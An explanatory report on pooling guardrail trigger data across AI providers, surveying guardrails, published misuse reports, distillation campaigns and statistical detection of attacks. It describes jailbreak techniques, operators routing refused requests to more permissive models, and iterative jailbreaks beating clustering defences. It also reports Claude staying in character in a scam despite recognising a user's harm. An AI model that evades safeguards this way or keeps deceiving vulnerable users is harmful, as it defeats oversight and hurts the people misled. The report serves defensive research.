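# Pooling Guardrail Trigger Data Across AI Deployments to Detect Attack Campaigns

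## Guardrails, trigger records and threat feeds

Companies that offer access to AI models (providers) surround those models with guardrails, which are filters or classifiers that flag or block harmful requests, outputs or actions. Each such flag or block is called a trigger and normally leaves a record. Providers mostly keep these records to themselves, often inside the one service where the trigger occurred. A deployment is one running service built on a model. Pooling guardrail trigger data means combining records from many deployments so that analysts can recognise attacks that appear only in part in any single service's records. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where firms have long exchanged signs of malicious software and hostile internet addresses as threat intelligence.

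A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its safeguards forbid. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to redirect the model, though some authors also use the term for jailbreaks. Other misuse involves no such trick, as when a person simply asks for help with a crime.

### Where guardrails sit

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, treats a guardrail as a function that takes in content and returns "allow" or "block". The content may be the user's prompt, the model's response, or the model's internal state while it computes. Some guardrails assess single words or word fragments, some assess a whole prompt or response, and some assess the entire conversation. Only guardrails that assess the entire conversation can detect an attack spread over several messages.

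An input guardrail checks the prompt before the model processes it, and an output guardrail checks the response. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that output checks take more time and computing power because they have to wait for the model and process more text. Either guardrail alone misses some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by scattering a request through harmless-looking material, or by having the model answer in coded language that meant nothing without the prompt. Anthropic then built a classifier that assesses the response together with the prompt. Testers hired to break the old system found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Against the new one they found 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate, though both counts are small.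 A shared record of guardrail triggers would therefore need to include both the prompt and the response, since either may look innocent alone.

A third place for a guardrail is inside the model. Models process text in small units called tokens, and at each token they compute long lists of numbers known as activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, so it adds little computation to what the model already does. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the company Reflection AI that produces a harm score at every token and raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. At the same threshold, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another collection.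 The rate of false positives (triggers caused by harmless activity) differed roughly tenfold because the traffic was different, even though the guardrail was the same, so raw trigger counts from two deployments are not directly comparable.

Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code runner or a mailbox, need further checks. Microsoft lets customers of Foundry, its platform for building on AI models, place guardrails at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed call to a tool, the material the tool returns, and the final output. The middle two matter most for prompt injection, because hostile instructions usually arrive through a tool. Toolkits often combine several detectors. LlamaFirewall, which *guardscope* (2026) reviews, includes a jailbreak detector, a check on whether the agent is keeping to its stated goal, and a scan of the code the agent writes.

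### From trigger to human review

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a request that looks like an attempt to make a weapon. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe scores the exchange as it unfolds and passes it to a larger classifier if the score is high enough. The system then averages the two scores. The researchers ran it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, or some 55,000 exchanges per million, and the two classifiers together flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million. Whoever runs a pool would have to choose between collecting escalations and collecting flags. The escalations contain far more harmless material, but also the near misses of people still working on an attack.

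Microsoft gives the clearest account of what happens after text is flagged, in its description of the process for the OpenAI models it hosts. Classifiers give the text a harm category and a severity. Software then scores the customer's wider pattern of use for signs of abuse, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether repeated jailbreak attempts suggest intent. The flagged material may then go to a reviewer, which by default is another AI model, and the monitoring system stores no prompts for this step. If the AI reviewer is not confident enough, an authorised employee may take over. According to Microsoft's privacy terms, that employee retrieves individual requests by ID from a secured workstation, with a manager's approval each time. If the abuse is confirmed, Microsoft e-mails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing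 access.

The provider's customer is the company that built the chatbot, and the provider may not be able to tell who typed a request. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, therefore recommends attaching a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for the end user, computed from an e-mail address or internal user number so that the address stays private. The code lets OpenAI delay or block one person's requests. If it is missing and high-risk requests recur, OpenAI sends a warning e-mail and then, usually after seven days, cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

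### What a trigger record holds

OpenAI says its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Microsoft attaches the customer's resource number to each request. The following example record combines these elements with what any online service normally logs.

| Field | Typical content | Does it identify a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the guardrail fired | Only in combination with other fields |
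| Guardrail version | The classifier and its threshold | No |
| Harm category | Violence, self-harm, prompt attack | No |
| Score | A probability or a severity level | No |
| Prompt and response | The text itself | Often, through names, employers or health details |
| Account | A customer number, sometimes a code for the end user | Yes, for whoever holds the key |
| Network data | Internet address, region | An address often does; a region does not |
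| Action taken | Annotated, delayed, blocked, banned | No |

The rest of a trigger record is hard to interpret without the guardrail version. Microsoft's customers can set the threshold for violent content at low, medium or high severity, so identical traffic through two customers' services can produce very different numbers of triggers. A sudden jump in a deployment's count may mean an attack or a changed setting.

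The fields that identify people are also the ones most likely to be missing. OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved business customers can have their content left out under an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which automated checks run across a customer's stored traffic and OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity, two of the eight fields. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that under a comparable Anthropic scheme, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it. By contrast, Anthropic keeps flagged consumer chats for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A pool would therefore receive full conversations from some deployments and almost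 nothing from others. Banks and hospitals, which have good reasons to want zero retention, would tend to contribute the least.

### Threat feeds, and how a prompt differs from a file

Antivirus software is the usual model for sharing such records. When analysts find a malicious program, they compute a signature from it. The simplest signature is a hash, a short code that is the same for every identical copy of a file. Other signatures describe a distinctive sequence of bytes inside the file. The antivirus company sends new signatures to all its customers, whose machines check their files against the list and can stop a malicious program the first time it appears there. A threat feed applies the same principle more widely, as a regularly updated stream of indicators, which are shareable signs of an attack such as an internet address, a pattern of account behaviour or a fingerprint of a prompt.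 Many industries circulate such warnings through member bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs).

*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025), a proposal by three Microsoft employees for matching prompts without exchanging them, draws the antivirus parallel directly. In its scenario, one service detects an attack and broadcasts a fingerprint of it. Other services then search their old logs for similar attacks, flag live traffic that resembles it, and train their own defences on what they find. Searching the logs may be the most useful step, because it can reveal an attack that has already succeeded.

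The parallel weakens because prompts are easier to alter than malware. Malware authors also change their files to escape signatures, but the altered program still has to run and do its damage, which limits the changes they can make. A prompt only has to keep its meaning, which can be worded in endless ways, and adding a comma is enough to change its hash. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that a single version will work. A list of exact signatures would be useless against them. Gill and colleagues instead convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing what a text means, so that reworded versions end up close together. Someone still has to decide how close two prompts must be to count as a match.

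Prompts also differ from malware because innocent people may write the same ones as attackers. Hardly anyone has an innocent use for a known piece of ransomware, but a poisoner, a student and a novelist may all ask about a toxin in similar words. Unlike a malicious file, which is the attacker's own work, a prompt flagged by mistake contains an ordinary customer's words, possibly including a bank account number. For this reason, Gill and colleagues strip out personal details first.

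### Who might pool with whom

The smallest pool combines trigger data from the services of one company. Gill and colleagues explain why companies often don't do this. A large firm may run an office assistant, a consumer chatbot and a coding agent as separate systems, each with its own logs and its own legal limits on moving customers' text. They warn that an attack caught by one service could go unnoticed in another for months. Their example is hypothetical, so how often this happens is unknown.

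A guardrail vendor could pool trigger data across its customers. Foundry's guardrails use the same Microsoft classifiers for every customer, so harm categories and scores mean the same thing throughout, whereas unrelated companies would have to negotiate shared definitions. The vendor could then notice an unusual kind of trigger rising at forty customers at once. Counts would be easier to combine than text, because Microsoft promises that no customer's prompts are available to another and stores material awaiting human review separately for each customer and region.

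Pools shared by rival AI companies would cover more of the services an attacker could use, since someone blocked by one provider can try another. They would also be harder to build, because the companies use different classifiers, define harm differently, and have secrets to protect from each other. Several leading AI companies already share some risk information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry nonprofit.

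Governments, the remaining partners, can investigate and prosecute, and they may know things about hostile groups that no company can see. They already help test some guardrails. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for attacking versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Such testing doesn't require records of real users, but sharing trigger records would mean giving governments those records. Customers have more to fear from a mistaken flag in a police file than from one in a provider's log.

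### What a pool might find

Pooled trigger data could reveal a new attack technique. When someone finds a new way around safeguards and it spreads, similar triggers begin to appear among accounts that have nothing else in common. Detecting this pattern requires the text of prompts, or fingerprints of it, but not the senders' identities. Failed attempts could also give warning well before an attack succeeds, if criminals work anything like the testers of Anthropic's final system, who made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious hole. But criminals have more reason than paid testers to hide, and may practise on a model that nobody monitors.

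When one provider has banned a person or group and wants others to recognise them, internet addresses, e-mail accounts and payment details matter more than anything they typed. OpenAI warns its business customers that blocking a user achieves little if the user can open a new account. A banned user can also move to another provider. User codes of the kind OpenAI recommends would not by themselves let the new provider recognise that user, because two companies that compute the codes from their own internal numbers will produce different codes for the same person.

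The hardest target is a coordinated campaign, in which one operation spreads its work over many requests, accounts or providers. Anthropic says its classifiers can detect some attacks, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only by looking across many requests. OpenAI describes bad actors who coordinate between accounts or pass off threats as routine research. Such campaigns are the strongest argument for pooling, but pooled triggers can miss them, because if each request looks harmless by itself, no guardrail fires and there is no trigger to share. In June 2026, Anthropic responded by requiring 30 days' retention of all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, flagged or not. A pool of trigger records would hold much less data, and could reveal a campaign only if enough of its requests had triggered guardrails.

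Would a pool give providers earlier warning than they get alone, and would its drawbacks be acceptable? A warning counts as earlier only if it reaches a provider before its own guardrails and analysts would have caught the attack, and in time to act. The drawbacks are that pooling could expose customers' words to outsiders, reveal to attackers which of their methods have been noticed, and let one company's false positive shut an innocent person out of several services at once.

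## What AI companies publish about misuse, and what it shows

Pooling trigger records helps most against attackers who use several services, so the case for it depends on how common those attackers are. Most of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe users they have caught and banned. Companies write these reports to warn others and to show that they act on abuse. The reports are good evidence that something happens but poor evidence of how often, because companies don't design them as statistics.

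### Who reports, and what they count

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most. OpenAI began publishing reports in early 2024. By October, it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, according to *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). From February 2025 to June 2026, the company issued a report every four months. The February 2026 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, contains seven case studies on scams, covert propaganda and suspicious approaches to US officials.

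Since August 2026, OpenAI has reported more often and on fewer cases at a time. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers an early August disclosure about fraud in the Cambodian town of Poipet. Later that month, OpenAI described a single cluster of Russian accounts that promoted a dubious think tank (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). By 9 October it had made two more disclosures, one about distillation (The News International, *ChatGPT under attack?*, 2026) and one about Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

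Anthropic published general threat reports in March, August and November 2025. In February 2026 it published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post on one type of abuse, and in June it published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of banned accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, collects about forty cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from hacking and state surveillance to weapons design. Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel cases, and warns that they are not typical misuse.

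Google and Microsoft have large security teams that track hackers of every kind, and they tend to publish findings on AI misuse as part of that wider work. Anthropic notes that Google published a tracker on adversarial distillation earlier in 2026. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described CaptiveCrunch, its name for a way of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic reported on the same method. It had found the attackers among its own users, so it could describe how they used AI to build target lists, run phishing campaigns and sort the stolen data. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and links it to Russian espionage. Meta, which also develops models, has reported mainly on fake accounts on its social networks.

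The companies also count different things. In September Anthropic's usual unit was the operation, which it labels with a GTG ("generative threat group") number. An operation can involve a single account, such as the one somebody used to mass-produce tweets about Kenyan politics, or many, such as the 29 that a fake-news producer in Bangladesh rotated through. A French advertising agency needed only one Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites. OpenAI often doesn't give the number of accounts. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of Chinese accounts without saying how many were in either.

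| Date | Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Operations disrupted since January | More than 20 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Case studies | 7 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Exchanges in three distillation campaigns | More than 16 million |
| June 2026 | Guru and colleagues | Banned accounts with enough detail to classify | 832 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Clusters of accounts | 2 |
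| September 2026 | Anthropic | Notable cases | About 40 |
| October 2026 | The News International | Accounts that OpenAI linked to one distillation campaign | More than 15,000 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish indicators, but seldom the kind that would reveal a jailbreak. For a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic lists web domains, an internet address and the technical names of two apps, and says it sent further details directly to Apple and Google. OpenAI's case studies name websites, hashtags and social media accounts. Both companies mostly paraphrase prompts. Anthropic printed one in its February post, but only as an approximation of what the attackers typed. Another provider could search its logs for the domains and addresses, but would have little to compare with its own users' prompts. In the biology cases, Anthropic also withholds countries, institutions and research techniques,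 because naming them could expose working scientists to harm.

The companies also don't use a common set of names for attackers. In February OpenAI reported on a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who described efforts to harass the dissident Teacher Li. In June it reported that another Chinese cluster of accounts had tried to generate insults against him. In September Anthropic described what it believes was a municipal cyber police unit in China that monitored his account. An outside reader can't tell whether these were three operations or parts of one. A shared identifier can help answer such questions. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connected a cluster of ChatGPT accounts with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked. In at least one case, the e-mail address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

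The two companies do share one measure for influence operations, the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on a single platform, up to six. It measures how far propaganda spread, which may have little to do with how heavily its makers used a model. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic rated it only Category Two because few real people seem to have read them.

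### The study of 832 banned accounts

The June study comes closest to a statistical account of misuse. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigation. The researchers included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, and they do not say how many they left out.

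They summarized each account's activity, picked out the methods it described, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that groups several hundred techniques under 14 broad aims called tactics. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Most attackers wanted help with preparation. 574 accounts (69%) used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network.

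Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these factors because multiplying them, as many security formulas do, would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how concerning an account looks, and the researchers warn that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

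The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The average score over the year was 46.8, and the accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4. One operation, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, scored the full 100. It used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another by itself. Ranking accounts by the variety of techniques in their trigger records would have placed it well below the top.

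The jump from 33.5% to 56.1% is large, but these are shares of the accounts that Anthropic caught and could classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. An invented example shows that better detection alone could produce a rise this large. Suppose that 1,000 serious attackers and 2,000 minor ones use Claude in each half-year, and that nothing about them changes. In the first half, Anthropic catches and documents 10% of each group, so 100 of the 300 documented attackers are serious, or 33%. In the second half, a new detector raises the catch rate for serious attackers to 25%, while the rate for minor ones stays at 10%. Now 250 of the 450 documented attackers are serious, or 56%.

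The same point can be put as a formula:

serious-to-minor ratio in the sample = serious-to-minor ratio among all attackers × (catch rate for serious attackers ÷ catch rate for minor attackers)

In Anthropic's data, the ratio on the left rose by a factor of about 2.5, from about 0.50 to 1.28. A real change in the attackers, a change in the catch rates, or any mixture of the two could explain the whole rise. Nobody knows the catch rates, so these explanations can't be separated.

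The selection and scoring of accounts could affect the result in other ways. An account that runs for weeks gives Anthropic more activity to classify than one it bans after the first message. The risk score is partly based on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so updating them could change both which accounts enter the sample and how they score. Because the score includes the model's contribution, a more capable Claude might also raise the scores of attackers whose behavior hasn't changed. The study also treats each account as one actor, although the Bangladeshi operator in Anthropic's September collection had 29 accounts.

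Some of the evidence does point to a real change. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, so richer documentation of the later accounts probably doesn't explain the rise. The mix of activity also shifted. Tool development fell by 12%, while account discovery, which attackers usually do after breaking in, rose by 8.9%. This fits the researchers' view that people are increasingly using AI during live intrusions, though the data come from the same selected accounts. They also write that the number of such attackers is growing, but give no half-yearly counts.

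### Attackers who use more than one provider

The dating-app network that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 is an example of one operation dividing its work among providers. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, mainly for American users. It advertised their members as human, but about three in four of the profiles users saw were AI personas. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people. Users spent in-app coins to keep the conversations going.

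Claude played the personas and wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. The studio also hired people to handle live video calls, and a smaller model from another company suggested replies for them to send. The smaller model also rated faces for attractiveness and checked photographs and voices. A third model edited the profile pictures. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed what it had learned to the companies whose models the studio had also used.

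Pooling guardrail triggers would probably not have exposed this network. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the users were paying under false pretences. In a few of the sampled cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. The companies behind the other models presumably saw routine requests for short replies and edited pictures. Anthropic connected this activity through an investigation, but does not say what prompted it.

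Another case did begin with a trigger. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, planned at a military research institute, would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of subject and institution. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service.

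The platform's developers had noticed that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, and had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days. The developers then routed biology prompts to more permissive models from the start. Their software test failed if Claude received a prompt it would normally reject.

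Such a change could look like good news to Anthropic, because its guardrails would trigger less often. The other provider might see a rise without knowing where it came from, or see nothing if its guardrails did not cover the subject. Pooling both companies' counts might reveal the shift. The original block was also a single event, which no statistical alarm would have picked out. It was followed up because a person looked at which institution the request came from.

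Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, moved between models for a similar reason. It wanted examples of strong models solving hacking challenges, and first tried Fable, which Anthropic describes as its top generally accessible model. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then observed Zhipu employees switching to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and to another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. The other company's model solved the challenges, and Claude mostly graded the answers. When attackers compare guardrails in this way, their success depends on the least protected model, and its provider may not know that others have already blocked the same people.

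OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reported that the company was increasingly disrupting attackers who appeared to use several models. One, a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban, used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. In February 2026, OpenAI described a probably Russian user who wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT and asked it for image prompts for Google's Gemini. The user also had ChatGPT edit a picture that seems to have come from Gemini, and the edited version became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya.

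A refusal does not always stop an operation. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and cartoons on several websites, but they did not appear to come from its models. The user also said that teams ran the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, which OpenAI could not confirm. If they did, pooled data would miss part of the work, because a model running on an attacker's own computer sends no telemetry to a provider.

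So attackers do sometimes work across providers, but it is much harder to say how often. A provider usually learns by accident that an operation also used another company's model, when a user mentions Gemini in a prompt or pastes in another model's output, so many cases must go unrecognised. But the companies also select striking cases for publication, and an operation that used three models is more striking than one that used a single chatbot. Unrecognised cases make cross-provider operations look rarer than they are, while selection makes them look more common, and nobody can say which effect is larger.

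### Shared access and the scale of illicit distillation

The strongest evidence that the same people use several providers comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Illicit distillation means covertly collecting a competitor's outputs, without permission, to train a model on them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says Chinese labs therefore used proxy services, which open many accounts under false identities and resell the access.

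In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the campaigns to the labs partly by using IP addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors behave the same way on their own platforms. This is direct evidence that some actors operate across providers, though Anthropic does not name the companies or say how many cases they confirmed.

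By September the figures were far larger. Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None given |
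| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Much of that rise may be real, but the figures don't show how much. They cover different periods, so DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's even though DeepSeek sent more exchanges per day, some 860,000 compared with about 250,000 if Moonshot's campaign lasted the full three months. The February post gave no dates for its figures. It also didn't include Alibaba, whose campaign is by far the largest, and Anthropic does not say whether that campaign started later or had gone undetected.

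The totals also depend on what is counted as part of a campaign. Over the same ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through one stage of Zhipu's operation and more than 3 million for Zhipu as a whole. OpenAI's October disclosure gave a number of accounts, more than 15,000, which cannot be converted into exchanges. Anthropic competes with these labs and used its February post to argue for US export controls. It has published its conclusions and a few examples, but not the logs others would need to check its attributions.

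The proxy services also make it harder to match attackers by account or address. When Anthropic banned the first group of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic had earlier found a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. In September, Anthropic described a reseller with a dozen or more customers, including a scientist preparing a grant application on the family of viruses that causes smallpox. MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company, and that reseller offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models.

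If two providers compare lists and find the same internet address on both, they may have found one attacker, or just two customers of the same reseller. The match would still help them find accounts that break their access rules, but it would be much weaker evidence of what any one person intended. The relayed conversations also include ordinary users' words, and some contained names, e-mail addresses and company data.

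One attack supports the idea that failed attempts can give early warning. An unnamed lab sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's step-by-step reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority. The lab then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. Thousands of varied failures from one source would be conspicuous to anyone watching for them at the time. Anthropic does not say whether it noticed the test before the main attack began.

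### The numbers that are missing

Knowing how many cases a provider finds only through outside tips would help in judging what a pool would add. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic says its investigations can start from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, but it does not say how much each contributes.

Anthropic credits its own detection or investigations for seven of the nine influence operations in the September collection. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI about people who had returned to its platform after a ban. In OpenAI's February report, one of the seven cases began with a lead from Meta, and OpenAI does not explain how it found the rest. Tips from other companies evidently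 uncover some operations that a provider had not yet acted on. But one case in nine and one in seven, both from hand-picked sets, are not enough to estimate a rate.

Delay, the time between an attacker's first request and detection, is just as hard to measure because the reports give only partial information about it. One hacker who targeted European political parties ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid account. Anthropic caught MiniMax's first campaign while it was still running, before the company had released the model it was training. The published cases rarely give the dates of the first request, the first trigger and the ban together. Without those dates, nobody can work out how much time a tip from another provider would have saved.

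The reports also lack totals for triggers, along with the share of triggers and bans that turned out to be mistakes. Without these, outsiders cannot work out whether misuse is growing. What the public sees is the end of a chain:

published cases = attacks × share detected × share published

OpenAI counted more than 20 operations in the first ten months of 2024, wrote up seven cases in February 2026 and described two clusters that June. The drop reflects a change in what the company chose to count and write about, so it isn't evidence that misuse of ChatGPT fell. Misuse could have risen throughout this period.

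Trigger totals alone would not show whether misuse had increased. A provider's guardrails might fire 100,000 times in one quarter and 150,000 times in the next, after the provider installs a more sensitive classifier. If half of the first quarter's triggers were false positives, 50,000 were genuine. If 70% of the later triggers were false positives, only 45,000 were genuine. Genuine triggers would then have fallen by a tenth even though the total rose by half. Changes in traffic also affect the comparison, because the same number of harmful requests is half as many per user once a service has doubled its users.

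Anthropic has shown that companies can publish at least some of this data. It reported the share of Claude traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers flagged, but only for one model in one month, and without the volume of traffic or the share of flags that reviewers confirmed. To show a usable trend, a company would need to publish all three figures for at least two periods with the same guardrail settings, or test the old and new settings on the same traffic.

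## Detecting a new attack in pooled trigger counts

A provider's total trigger count reflects false positives and changes in settings as well as attacks, so a new attack can spread for weeks without changing the total much. Analysts have a better chance of detecting it if they group similar triggers and track each group separately. They estimate how many triggers each group normally receives, test for a rise above that level, and read a sample to find out what caused the rise. Pooling mainly helps with the test, because small rises at several providers can add up to one large enough to detect.

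### Why a single trigger is a poor warning

Suppose the members of a pool handle 100 million requests, 1,000 of them malicious. Their guardrails catch 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones.

true triggers = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

false triggers = 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

genuine share = 900 ÷ 100,900 ≈ 0.9%

An analyst who opened triggers at random would read about 112 for every real attack. Reading all the triggers at two minutes each would take about 3,400 hours. The guardrails in this example are good, but most triggers are false alarms because the base rate, the share of requests that are malicious, is only 1 in 100,000.

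Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about intrusion detection systems, which monitor computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a system's usefulness more than the share of intrusions it catches, and that an acceptable false alarm rate would be around 1 in 100,000. In the example above, guardrails could wrongly flag only about 1 in 111,000 harmless requests if half the triggers were to be genuine.

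The assumed rate of 0.1% is realistic for the best current systems. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Those rates amount to 50,000 and 380,000 flags per 100 million requests, including any flags on real attacks. Assuming 90% detection at such a low rate is more optimistic, because Alfano and colleagues reached 93.1% with a threshold that allowed flags on up to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions.

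A detector's false positive rate on real traffic may also differ from its published rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four small open models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied it to prompts from real users. One detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the model. Setting thresholds on real users' prompts brought the rate back close to 5%, but the detector then missed more attacks. Pool members would therefore have to measure their background rate on their own traffic.

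Adding providers does not make a single trigger more likely to be true, so any gain from pooling has to come from patterns among the triggers. Five times as many requests of the same kind would produce 4,500 true triggers and about 500,000 false ones, and the true share would still be 0.9%.

### Grouping similar triggers

The usual way to form groups is to cluster prompts with similar embeddings. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a system that does this across accounts as requests arrive. For 99% of requests, it adds little delay compared with an ordinary monitor.

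Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) built a version and describe it in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. Each cluster's centre is the average of its members' embeddings. The software compares a new request's embedding with every centre using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings pointing in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. If the best match scores at least 0.6, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. Once a cluster has five members, a second language model reads a sample of its requests and judges whether they amount to an attack.

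This system clusters every request, flagged or not. A pool would cluster only triggers, and its members might compare fingerprints instead of prompts.

Sabolić and colleagues tried two automated methods that search for a jailbreak by testing one variation after another. Against a guardrail that judged each request alone, the methods succeeded on 77% and 80% of 35 harmful tasks. Clustering cut these rates to 0% and 9%. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the defence, success rose to as much as 100%. The runs behind these success rates contained no ordinary traffic, so they don't show how clearly an attack would stand out among millions of harmless requests.

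Attackers who have not adapted can trigger guardrails many times. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), which introduced one of the two methods, reports using 660,000 queries to develop a single jailbreak. The paper suggests that monitoring requests in batches might catch the many flags these queries produce.

Clusters can also help analysts discount thousands of harmless triggers at once. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic used to cluster conversations its safety classifiers had flagged. Whole clusters turned out to be false positives, including requests for help with CVs and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

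### Estimating the normal rate

The simplest estimate of a group's normal rate is its average over recent weeks, calculated separately for weekdays and weekends and for each guardrail version. Even this estimate is hard to get right because normal use changes over time. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, searched about a million real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, for groups of accounts that were secretly working together. Thresholds set on early weeks and never updated gave false alarms in 12% of weeks instead of the intended 1%, because users' interests had changed.

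Regular updating solves that problem, but if a campaign grows slowly during the weeks used to estimate the baseline, it becomes part of what counts as normal. In Khilar's tests, a slow start cut the most robust detector's detection rate from 98% to 32% and another's from 89% to zero. Khilar advises providers to keep a frozen copy of the old baseline alongside the updated one.

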